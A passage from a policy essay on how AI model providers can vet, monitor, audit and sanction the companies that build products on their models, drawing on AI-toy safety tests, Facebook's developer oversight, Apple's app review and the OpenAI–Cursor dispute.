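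The sign-up results are more solid, since PIRG tried the process itself. Google did worst when judged by its own rules. It is the only one of the five known to forbid its API in products for under-18s, yet it did not ask a company with "Toy" in its name whether it made toys. Anthropic did ask, and PIRG still built its bear on Anthropic's platform. That is not necessarily a failure, because Anthropic allows children's products that follow its guidelines, but asking achieves little unless the provider acts on the answer. NBC also found that developers who signed up as "individuals" rather than "organizations" never saw those guidelines, and a one-person toy company could have chosen either option in good faith.

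The experiment tested only entry controls. A simulated bear that nobody sells produces almost no traffic, so the experiment does not show whether the providers would have noticed a real toy with thousands of users.

OpenAI responded that every developer must follow its policies, that it acts when it finds violations, and that it runs classifiers to help ensure its services do not harm minors. Anthropic said developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell users that the product is powered by AI. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC.

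Cross finds it contradictory for companies to bar children from their own chatbots and then let "anyone with a credit card" use the same technology to make a children's product. Park (2026), PIRG's president, similarly objects to leaving child safety to third parties "we know nothing about". Providers can reply that an integrator can make a product safer than the bare chatbot by limiting its subjects and filtering its replies, and Kumma's improvement suggests this is possible. But Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and found that 27% of the outputs were unsuitable for children, despite guardrails designed for children. A provider therefore can't assume that a company knows how to make children's products safe just because it says it makes them.

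### What to ask before granting access

A provider could check an integrator's identity, ask about its product, and review the riskier products more closely before they go live.

An email address and a credit card identify someone who can pay. A stronger check would establish the registered company, a responsible person, and the website where the product is sold. This would make it harder for a suspended developer to return under another name, and it would give the provider a domain to search when a complaint arrives. A determined developer could still use a relative's company, and the check would miss anyone who buys through a reseller that does not run the same checks. Verifying identity also reveals little about safety. The provider could confirm all these details for the company that makes the homework helper without learning that the speaker has no parental alert.

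Providers can learn the most useful fact about a product cheaply by asking integrators to declare its purpose. They could start by asking who will use the product and what it is called. Cross thinks an AI company should at least know which of its customers have declared a children's product, Landymore reports. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022. Providers should ask individuals as well as organisations, and repeat the question from time to time, because a company that starts with a tool for teachers may later sell it to their pupils.

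Some integrators will lie, but a false answer gives the provider grounds to act without proving that the product is dangerous. Careless integrators are probably more common than dishonest ones, and most who build products for children would tick the box saying so. The provider could then send them the right guidelines and switch on a stricter filter.

If an integrator declares that its product is for children, the provider could also ask for the system prompt, a description of the safeguards and the results of the integrator's own tests before lifting a low limit on use. This would be slower than a 15-minute sign-up, but it would affect only a small group. The provider could then identify a company that has no plan for a conversation about self-harm, but would have to test the finished product to identify one that has a good plan and doesn't follow it.

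Amazon recently introduced this kind of review for AI toys sold on its site. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, Giella (2026) reports that brands must now get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Products from eight brands, including Alilo, Miko and Curio, have disappeared from the site. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, says that a few toys have "slipped through the cracks" and that Amazon has not explained how it will approve toys in future. Still, the policy shows that a company with a huge number of sellers can single out one kind of product for review.

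Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many were promoted for children as young as three, although the age setting showed 16 to 18. Amazon can spot this contradiction more easily than a model provider because it already has the listings, but a provider could find it in a minute by asking the integrator for a link.

### What classifiers find in the traffic

Once the product is running, the provider can check its traffic automatically with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "sexual content" or "instructions for making a weapon". Some can block a reply before the integrator receives it, and others raise an alert for staff to review. Classifiers work best on content that is unacceptable in any product.

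Classifiers are less reliable when an answer's suitability depends on the product. In November 2026 NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" with children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, when adult journalists asked, the toy described the mass killings and rapes of the Rohingya genocide and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. A classifier without the information that these answers came from a toy might not flag them.

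Contixo's website says that its cat runs on ChatGPT, but *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) points out that nobody has established which model it used. If the cat does run on ChatGPT, OpenAI's classifiers either did not flag the conversations or did not stop them. If Contixo had declared an audience of three-year-olds, OpenAI could have applied a filter that blocks descriptions of rape even when they are historically accurate.

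Long conversations can also make harmful use harder to detect. PIRG found in 2026 that the filters of the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda became less reliable as a conversation went on. The panda gave testers a "detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives. A classifier that reads only the latest question might treat it as a harmless request about kitchen drawers. Integrators often resend the whole conversation with each request, so the provider could check all of it. But if an integrator sends only the last few lines to save money, the provider can't check the earlier ones.

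Providers can also look for patterns across an account. If a developer says its product serves office workers, but use rises at four in the afternoon and falls at bedtime, and the questions are short and simple, the provider should check whether children are using it. Comparing payment details or system prompts could show that two accounts belong to the same developer, which would help test the suspicion that FoloToy returned under another name. These clues are rarely conclusive. An app for adults learning English may produce much the same traffic as a toy, and a returning developer can avoid detection by changing suppliers or rewriting its prompt.

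None of this would reveal what a product does outside the conversation. PIRG found, for example, that the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this. The model's traffic may contain no trace of such behavior.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 violators and 9,990 innocent accounts, or 10,890 in all. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are violators, and the classifier misses the other 100 violators.

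The result looks strange for a classifier that is right about 99% of the time. It happens because innocent accounts outnumber violators by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces a lot of false alarms. If *b* is the share of accounts that break the rules, *s* the share of violators that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of other accounts that it flags, then the share of flagged accounts that are violators is

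*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% would increase the result only from 8% to 9%. Raising *b* increases it much more, and a provider can do that by looking first at a group in which violations are common.

Providers can find such a group by using a list of declared purposes. Suppose 5,000 accounts say they make children's products, and 200 of them break the rules. The classifier is as accurate as before.

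| Group | Accounts | Violators | Violators flagged | Others flagged | Violators among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Declared children's products | 5,000 | 200 | 180 | 48 | 79% |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 800 | 720 | 9,942 | 7% |

The total number of alerts stays the same, but the provider now knows which to review first. If its staff had time to review only 228 accounts, they would find about 19 violators by picking at random from all the alerts, but 180 by starting with the declared children's products.

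The list would still help if some toymakers lied about their purpose. If half of the 200 violators did so, they would not be on the list. The classifier would flag 90 violators and 48 other accounts on it, so 65% of those alerts would be correct. The classifier might also make more mistakes with children's products, since children ask blunt questions about bodies and death. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent accounts on the original list, 43% of the alerts would be correct, which is still five times the share for accounts in general.

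All these figures are invented, and the 4% violation rate on the list could easily be too low. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 failed badly, though seven toys are too few to estimate a rate.

The example is a strong argument against suspending accounts automatically after one alert, because the provider would cut off about 11 innocent customers for every violator. It is a weaker argument against monitoring. Reviewing all 10,890 accounts at 20 minutes each would take 3,630 hours, or about a year's work for two people, which a large provider can afford. But if the classifier produced as many new alerts every week, the provider would need about a hundred reviewers and would have to decide which alerts to read first.

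### Monitoring without reading the conversations

That calculation assumes a reviewer can read the conversation to check whether the alert is correct. Under a zero-retention agreement like OpenAI's, the reviewer may have only a category and a severity level. An alert marked "sexual content, high" could come from a toy, a novelist's writing tool or a clinic. The provider would have to ask the integrator about it, and the integrator has a reason to call the alert a mistake.

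The provider would also be unable to find a phrase spoken to a toy unless it looked for the phrase as each request arrived. It could not use a suspended customer's old system prompt for comparison if it had never kept the prompt. It would still have payment details, volume of use, and whatever the integrator had declared about its product.

A declared purpose is most valuable when the provider can read little of what passes through its model. Asking for one doesn't intrude on end users' privacy, because the company describes its product and nobody has to read what users write. As a condition of zero data retention, a provider could require the customer to name each product and its intended users, and to report any changes. It could also ask the customer to investigate serious alerts itself and report what it found. A dishonest customer could still lie, but the provider would have a written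 record of what it claimed.

Providers have good reasons not to solve the problem by keeping every conversation. In January 2026 the toy company Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its AI toys open to the public, according to Antipov. A provider that stored the conversations of every toy built on its model would hold a far larger collection. It could reduce the danger by keeping only flagged conversations, deleting them after a short time, and letting few people read them. This would still be worse for privacy than keeping nothing, and a false alarm would expose a child's conversation to a stranger.

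Privacy law can also discourage providers from asking whether a product is for children. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act places duties on online services that know they are collecting personal information from children under 13. A provider might fear that a list of children's products would be evidence of such knowledge. This resembles the argument that a provider should avoid inspecting products because of what it might learn, and it is unpersuasive when a customer's name, such as PIRG AI Toy Inc., already suggests that its product is for children.

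### Complaints from outside

Outsiders found the problems with Kumma, the Alilo bunny and the Pixie-Paw by buying the toys and talking to them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report, which suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had not led it to act. Few families may have had similar conversations with the bear, or sexual content in a toy's traffic may have looked like an adult's use of an ordinary chatbot.

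Complaints can reveal problems that the traffic doesn't show, but they usually arrive after the product is on sale, and they depend on somebody noticing. A three-year-old is unlikely to report a problem with a stuffed cat. Parents may not know which company's model the toy uses, and if its advertising names the wrong company, they will complain to the wrong provider.

Retailers can act on a complaint more easily than model providers can. After NBC contacted them about the Pixie-Paw, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, and Amazon did so later. The retailers needed only the name of the product. A model provider has to match that name to an account, and OpenAI failed to do this when it searched for Alilo.

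Providers could fix much of this by recording product names at sign-up and requiring integrators to keep them current. When a journalist or parent complained about a toy, the provider could look it up and, if the name was missing, doubt the toymaker's claim to use its model. It could also say publicly whether a children's product is an approved use of its model. Cross argues that people have an interest in knowing which models they are dealing with. Some integrators would object because they consider their choice of supplier confidential, as Cursor apparently did with Kimi. That objection is weaker for a toy, and weakest when the maker already prints the model's name on the box.

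## Audit rights and the cost of inspecting many products

An audit right is a contractual right to inspect an integrator's product, records or safeguards. It can let a provider learn things that never appear in the traffic through its model, such as whether the homework helper's app alerts a parent when a child talks about self-harm. Current contracts give providers only a weak version of this right. The main argument against using a stronger one is that no company could inspect so many products.

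### Four kinds of audit

The lightest kind of audit is a request for documents. The provider might ask the homework company for its system prompt, its plan for conversations about self-harm and the results of its own tests. It could go further and inspect the safeguards, for example by having an engineer read the code that sends the alert. It could also buy the speaker in a shop and talk to it to test whether it alerts the parent. Or it could accept a certificate from an independent body that has tested the speaker against a published standard.

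| Kind of audit | What it could reveal about the homework helper | What it could miss | Needs the company's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | Whether the company has a plan for talk of self-harm | Whether the plan works | Yes |
| Inspection of safeguards | Whether the alert exists and is switched on | Faults that appear only in conversation | Yes |
| Test as an ordinary customer | What the speaker says and whether the alert arrives | Stored recordings, internal complaints, rare faults | No |
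| Independent certification | Whether the speaker meets the certifier's standard | Anything outside the standard, and later changes | Yes |

A company that knows an inspector is coming can prepare a version of its product that behaves better than the one it sells. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, using software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. A provider can largely avoid this problem by buying the speaker anonymously. Certification has a different advantage, because a company using three providers' models could show all of them the same certificate.

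### What current contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" to check that they follow its usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking this clause, so the homework company could not safely ignore a letter asking for its system prompt. The clause does not mention visits, access to code or test accounts. Anthropic's guidelines for products that serve minors do promise periodic audits, but a company that turned an inspector away could still argue that it had only agreed to provide information.

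OpenAI reserves fewer rights in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It may use customers' content to enforce its policies, but the main clauses give it no right to inspect a customer's product or records. Those clauses entitle the customer to an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security once a year. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* also lets customers audit OpenAI at their own expense where data protection law requires it, so the homework company may have a clearer right to an audit than OpenAI does.

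OpenAI has kept more power over products that run inside its own services. Anyone who shares a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, gives OpenAI permission to test it. OpenAI may also review the apps that connect to ChatGPT, though it accepts "no obligation" to do so. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* expressly allow it to verify compliance by monitoring use of the advertising API. OpenAI could easily add a similar sentence about inspecting products to its ordinary API terms.

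Financial regulators demand much more. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank that relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function to have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit in the contract. The bank's supervisor gets the same rights, and the supplier must cooperate with on-site inspections. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing let banks save money by auditing a common supplier together. Banks can also use outside certificates, but should not rely on them alone, year after year, for critical functions.

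In finance the customer audits the supplier, whereas a model provider would be a supplier auditing its customers. The comparison still shows how audit clauses can last despite competition. Every bank has to ask for them, so a supplier can't avoid them by switching to another bank. An integrator that dislikes one provider's audit clause can switch to a provider without one, unless the law requires every provider to include it.

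### Facebook's rules for outside developers

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a Facebook survey app that gathered personal data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Sues Cambridge Analytica, Settles with Former CEO and App Developer*, the FTC alleged that users were falsely told the survey collected nothing that could identify them. The privacy blogger Dissent (2019), in *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica For Deceiving Consumers*, reproduces the FTC's later finding that Cambridge Analytica had deceptively harvested data from tens of millions of people to profile voters. Few of them had installed the app, but Facebook at the time let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it.

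Facebook's rules already prohibited developers from passing such data to data brokers. When a newspaper exposed the transfer in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and accepted written assurances that everyone involved had deleted the data. In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed after an FTC investigation, alleges that Facebook did little to check the outside apps on its platform, which numbered more than 36 million in 2012. Developers had to tick a box accepting the rules, and Facebook generally did not screen them or their apps before giving them access to data. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not read the policy. Facebook also did not check whether apps needed the data they requested, although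 its rules allowed them to request only what they needed.

Facebook relied instead on punishing violations that came to its attention. According to the complaint, the punishment and its speed depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. Facebook also kept such poor records that, when it began investigating in 2018, it could not tell where most of the data had gone.

An independent assessor reviewed Facebook's privacy programme every two years under a 2012 FTC order. The Justice Department alleges that Facebook never told the assessor that money affected how it enforced its rules. Certification could fail in the same way, because a certifier can assess only what the company shows it or what it finds for itself.

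Facebook settled for a $5 billion penalty and new restrictions, and a court approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) records that Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and that two commissioners dissented. The claims about Facebook's checks are therefore allegations rather than court findings. The FTC did make a formal finding against Cambridge Analytica.

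The order that the FTC (2019) negotiated specifies how Facebook must supervise developers who receive its users' data. Each developer must certify once a year that it follows the rules, and state why it needs each type of data. If a developer fails to do this and does not correct the failure within 30 days, Facebook must cut off its access. Facebook must also monitor compliance with manual reviews and automated scans, and carry out audits or other tests at least every 12 months. It must base penalties only on the violation, the developer's malice or past record, and the law.

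Most of this would transfer easily to foundation models. The homework company could confirm every year that its speaker is for children aged 8 to 12 and that the alert works, and the provider could test some of these statements. A provider should also be at least as strict with a customer who spends $10 million a year as with one who spends $54,000.

The order has limits as a template, however. It binds one company that had allegedly broken an earlier order, and it concerns data that Facebook handed over rather than replies that a model generates. Its wording does not make entirely clear whether Facebook must test every developer each year or only run tests each year. A developer willing to mislead its own users would probably also sign a false certificate, so self-certification would do little to stop it.

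### How many conversations to test

The calculations that follow are illustrations with invented inputs. Suppose that the homework helper gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and that a tester holds *n* ordinary conversations with it. The chance that all of them go well is 0.999^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

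The tester therefore needs about 3,000 conversations. The number needed is roughly three divided by the fault rate, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000.

Even a fault this rare would produce about 50 dangerous answers a month if 5,000 children each had ten sessions a month with the speaker. But a tester who spends ten minutes on each conversation would need 500 hours to hold 3,000 of them. In two eight-hour days, the tester could hold 96 and would have only a 9% chance of seeing the fault.

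Many faults are much easier to find. An app with no parental alert fails every time, so a single conversation about self-harm reveals the fault. A tester can also concentrate on conversations where danger is likely. Suppose that 1% of children's conversations involve distress, and that the model answers one in ten of these badly. The overall fault rate is still one in 1,000, but a tester who talks only about distress needs 29 conversations, or about five hours, for a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer.

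Targeted tests find only the kinds of problems the tester thought of. They also miss faults that take longer to appear. Some of the toys PIRG tested became less reliable as conversations went on. A sensible test would therefore include a few very long sessions and some ordinary chat about dinosaurs or football. Even 3,000 clean conversations would not show that the speaker is safe, since a fault slightly rarer than one in 1,000 could still affect dozens of children a month.

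### Ninety auditors

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 products built on its model and audits the riskiest 1% once a year. If each audit takes two days, the 10,000 audits take 20,000 working days. At 220 working days a year per person, that requires about 90 full-time staff.

Two days would be enough to read the company's documents, try the alert, hold the 29 conversations about distress and write up the results. If each auditor costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the programme would cost about $18 million, compared with the $16.3 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. Auditing all 1,000,000 products this way would take about 9,100 people and $1.8 billion a year, which is hard to justify when most of them do things like summarise meetings.

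The provider has to know which products are the riskiest, which is another reason to ask integrators what they are building. It should also audit a small random sample of the rest, because some companies will describe their products wrongly. Audits also go out of date, since the homework company could pass in March and break its alert with an update in April. The provider would therefore need to repeat at least the cheap tests after a major change.

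### Is supervision impossible at this scale?

A provider could argue that it has no duty to supervise integrators at all:

1. A provider has too many integrators to inspect every product properly.
2. Supervising integrators means inspecting every product.
3. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
4. Therefore a provider has no duty to supervise its integrators.

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the provider helped create the difficulty of inspecting so many products by letting anyone with a credit card sign up. A restaurant that takes more bookings than its kitchen can safely handle cannot blame the number of diners. Similarly, growth did not excuse the Freecycle Network from controlling the use of its name. A provider that can't check children's products could stop selling access to companies that make them until it can.

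The number of products is no reason for a provider to skip audits, mainly because supervision does not require inspecting every product. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and the possibility of an audit makes other taxpayers more careful. The FTC's order applies to a platform that once had tens of millions of apps, and it combines annual statements from developers with scans, reviews and tests.

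How many products a provider could inspect depends on how closely it looks at each one. The best evidence comes from Apple, which reviews every app before it appears in the App Store. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, it reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. Submissions rose 17% from 2024, when there were 7,771,599, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. These figures include repeat submissions of the same app. The store had about 2.2 million apps.

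Apple therefore handles about 25,000 submissions a day. If each took two days of staff time, Apple would need about 83,000 reviewers, or about half its workforce. Its reviews must be far shallower than the audits described above. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple uses both human reviewers and AI, and that fraudulent or deceptive apps still occasionally get through. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025. Review may have missed some of these, and others may have turned fraudulent after passing, so a platform has to keep checking the apps it has approved.

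Apple has some advantages over a model provider. It receives the app itself, with the description and age rating customers will see, and on most iPhones an app cannot reach the public until Apple approves it. It also takes a commission on many sales, which helps pay for the reviews. A provider that offers its model through an API receives requests rather than a product, and the homework company can rewrite its system prompt at any time without submitting anything. A provider could get similar access only by requiring companies to submit their products, which most integrators would find burdensome.

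Apple's example therefore shows that a company can check millions of products, but not that anyone can check them well. Someone quickly reviewing the homework helper would probably notice that the company had described no parental alert, but would be unlikely to catch one dangerous answer in 1,000.

### Letting AI do the testing

AI could make the longer tests much cheaper. One model can play a nine-year-old who is bored with fractions, sad, or curious about matches, while another checks the conversation for dangerous replies. If each simulated conversation costs 30 cents, including the homework helper's own use of its model, 3,000 conversations with one product would cost $900. Testing 10,000 products this way would cost $9 million, half as much as the 90 auditors. A provider would pay even less because it would be running its own models.

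People would still have to check the results. If the reading model wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it produces about 30 false alarms per product, or 300,000 in all. Checking them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, roughly a year's work for six people, which the provider could easily manage.

Getting access to the finished product is harder. To test a speaker, somebody has to buy it, connect it, play sound at it and check a phone for the alert. The homework company could offer a test account that accepts text, but a dishonest company could give that account better safeguards than its customers get. A provider that can read the system prompt could instead run thousands of simulated conversations with the same prompt on its own servers. This would test the model's replies without involving the company, but it would leave out the company's filter and the alert. It would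 make sense to use AI to test the replies in bulk and have a person buy a speaker to test the rest.

Simulated children may also differ from real ones, who mumble, change the subject and repeat rude words. If the tester is the same model that runs the speaker, it may miss faults they share. Real transcripts would improve the simulation, but a provider should be reluctant to collect them from a children's product. The provider could instead ask the company to test the speaker with a small group of children whose parents have agreed.

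### What audits cost integrators

An audit before launch delays the product. In 2025, Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, equal to 18% of all rejections. Some of these rejections presumably led developers to fix real problems, and others may have held up harmless apps over small points. A toy company that misses December because of a provider's backlog could lose most of its year's sales. The provider could reduce this risk by promising a decision within a fixed time, or by letting the company sell a limited number of units during the audit.

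Companies also need a way to challenge mistakes. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or fewer than 2%. Apple says the number is low because most of the removals under appeal were for fraud or illegality. Its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* gives an average handling time of just under four days for complaints under a separate European procedure. But there were only 48 such complaints in the year to July 2025, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a provider could handle thousands.

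Trade secrets are a more serious worry, because the auditor may be a competitor. Cursor offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its users, but both companies also sell coding tools that compete with Cursor, so it would not want their engineers to study how its product works. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using its service to build a competing product, but they do not prohibit Anthropic from competing with its customers. They do treat customers' content as confidential and restrict what Anthropic may do with it. An integrator might still worry that an engineer who has read its code would remember it when working on a competing product.

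An independent auditor could solve most of this problem by reviewing the code and telling the provider only whether the product passed and what the company must fix. Buying and testing the product reveals only what any customer could find out. Providers should therefore start there, and ask to see the product's internals only if the test or a complaint gives them a reason.

An audit costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so it is a greater burden on the small one. If certification cost $20,000, the homework company would pay more than a third of its annual spending on the model, while a large toymaker would hardly notice the expense. The provider could reasonably absorb the cost of the two-day audit, which would be about $1,800 in staff time, or only 3% of the homework company's bill. Under OpenAI's own addendum, the party that wants the audit pays for it.

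Even free audits would take up staff time at a ten-person company, which could receive a different questionnaire from each of three providers. It would help if providers used a common questionnaire and accepted each other's results. Providers may also fear that inspecting products will make them liable for what they find. A good-faith safe harbour would address that fear better than reducing inspections.

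### When a reseller stands in between

A provider that sells through a reseller can keep its contractual right to ask customers for information. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud required them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, as its direct customers must (Anthropic, 2024). Terms for government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft give Anthropic the same right.

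But the provider may have little information to check the answers against. Under the Google terms, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use, but not the customer's content. An older version of its terms for Amazon's cloud also allowed Anthropic to be notified when a customer submitted harmful content. If the homework company bought access in this way and replied that its speaker was a tool for teachers, Anthropic might have nothing in its own records to contradict it.

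The right to ask also covers only the business that accepted the terms. If a toy brand hires a contractor and the contractor holds the cloud account, the brand may not have to answer the provider's questions. The Google and Amazon terms required customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own customers followed the usage policy. That would let Anthropic press the contractor about the brand's compliance, but not inspect the brand.

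To deal with this, a provider's contract could require the reseller to record the name and purpose of every product, pass the audit clause on to whoever sells the finished product, and run tests when the provider asks. A reseller that offers models from several providers could run one audit for all of them, much as banks share a single audit of a common supplier. Smaller providers might struggle to get such terms from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also their route to many customers.

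### After the weights have been downloaded

An open-weight developer often has no contract under which it could demand an audit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these, 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21% had a usage policy. About 61% used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use and change the model for almost any purpose.

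Adding a usage policy to such a licence may achieve little. As Chae and colleagues explain, a permissive licence grants broad rights without requiring anyone to agree to further terms. A separate policy usually needs the user's consent, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that people could reach only through a link they never had to click. The Chinese company Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but the models' documentation does not mention it, so a toymaker could download a model and read everything that came with it without learning that the policy existed.

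Chae and colleagues propose a licence for open models, with the usage policy attached, and a download page where people must acknowledge the safety information. A developer could add an audit clause to such a licence. But before auditing anyone, the developer would have to find out who was using the model in a product, and a careless toymaker could get a modified copy from someone who had removed the licence.

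Good documentation can help companies that want to make a safe product. Nearly all of the 500 models had a model card, a document describing the model, and three-quarters of the cards included some safety information. Much of it was too vague to use. The homework company could not learn which conversations the developer tested, or when the safeguards failed, from a warning that a model "may generate harmful content." More popular models did not have noticeably better documentation. Partnership on AI suggests that developers also supply safety tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a free model that helps integrators filter dangerous replies. The homework company could install it in an afternoon, but nobody could require it to.

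Hosting platforms have more control than the developer, but how much depends on whether they run the model or only distribute its files. A site that only distributes files can remove a model that people repeatedly misuse, or make it harder to find, but it cannot see what happens on a toymaker's own servers. A host that runs the model, such as Fireworks, can monitor its use and could also ask customers what they are building on Kimi K3, even if Moonshot doesn't know about them.

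Anyone can still buy the finished product and test it. If an open-weight developer found that a talking bear built on its model had no parental alert, it could not switch the bear off, but it could tell the toymaker, the shops that sell the bear and the product-safety regulator, and publish its test conversations for parents to read. Journalists have already persuaded large American retailers to remove an AI toy in this way, without a contract with anyone involved.

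## Revoking access

A provider that runs its own model can respond to a dangerous product in several ways, from sending a warning to cutting off the integrator's access. A severe sanction can harm people who depend on the product, and a provider can use these powers against a competitor.

### From a warning to a cutoff

Every request to a hosted model includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. Before the model runs, the server checks which models and tools the account may use and how much text it may send per minute. Most sanctions other than warnings change these permissions, and they can take effect almost immediately.

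| Sanction | How it works | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The provider writes to the integrator and sets a deadline | The integrator's staff |
| Throttling | The server accepts fewer requests per minute and rejects the rest | End users, who get slow or missing replies at busy times |
| Loss of one feature | The server refuses calls to one model or tool, such as image generation | People who use that feature |
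| Suspension | The server refuses every request, but the account stays in place | End users and the integrator, until access returns |
| Termination | The provider closes the account and ends the contract | The integrator, which needs another model, and end users if it can't find one |
| Refusal to supply future models | The account keeps its current models but can't call new ones | The integrator, which falls behind its rivals |

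If a provider suspended the homework company's access, the speaker's next request would return an error, and the child would hear nothing unless the company had prepared for this. The company could connect the speaker to another provider's model in an afternoon, but it might need weeks to test how the new model talks to children. A sudden suspension could therefore push a careless company into releasing a less safe product.

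The provider can suspend a single product only if it can tell that product apart from the company's others. If the company runs the speaker and a quiz app for teachers on the same API key, suspending the key stops both. Providers should therefore require a separate key for each product.

Throttling is a poor response to dangerous answers, since the product still gives them, only less often. It is more useful against suspicious volumes of requests, or for limiting a product's growth during an investigation. It is also hard to detect, because slow replies could just mean the provider is busy.

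Refusing to supply future models does the least immediate harm to end users. But providers eventually retire old models, so if the refusal lasts long enough, it has the same effect as termination.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the parent company of Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's.

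Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its contract with Cursor. A change-of-control clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract provided. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it had but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

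OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its rules, though it did not accuse Cursor of breaking them. It pointed to contract violations by other Musk companies, saying that Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to the market research firm IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the admission concerned distillation, meaning that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Cursor handles a huge number of OpenAI's answers to difficult programming tasks, which would be valuable training data for Grok.

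Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, though Cursor had reason to play down the loss. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

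Developers would have kept some access. In its guidance, OpenAI suggested that they use their own API keys, install its Codex coding extension inside Cursor, or connect through a service such as Amazon Bedrock. But their own keys would work only in Cursor's local chat and agent features, not in autocomplete, automatic model selection or agents that run in the cloud. Developers would also have to pay OpenAI separately for what they used.

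European law offered the developers little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice. The rules don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off, and nobody has ruled on whether they cover model APIs at all. The developers' notice period came from a contract they had never seen, between two other companies.

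OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access instead of ending it on 12 November, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. The companies' announcements did not describe these protections, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

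### Anthropic and Windsurf

A year earlier, Anthropic had given another coding company, Windsurf, much less notice. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the case. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, before either company had officially announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

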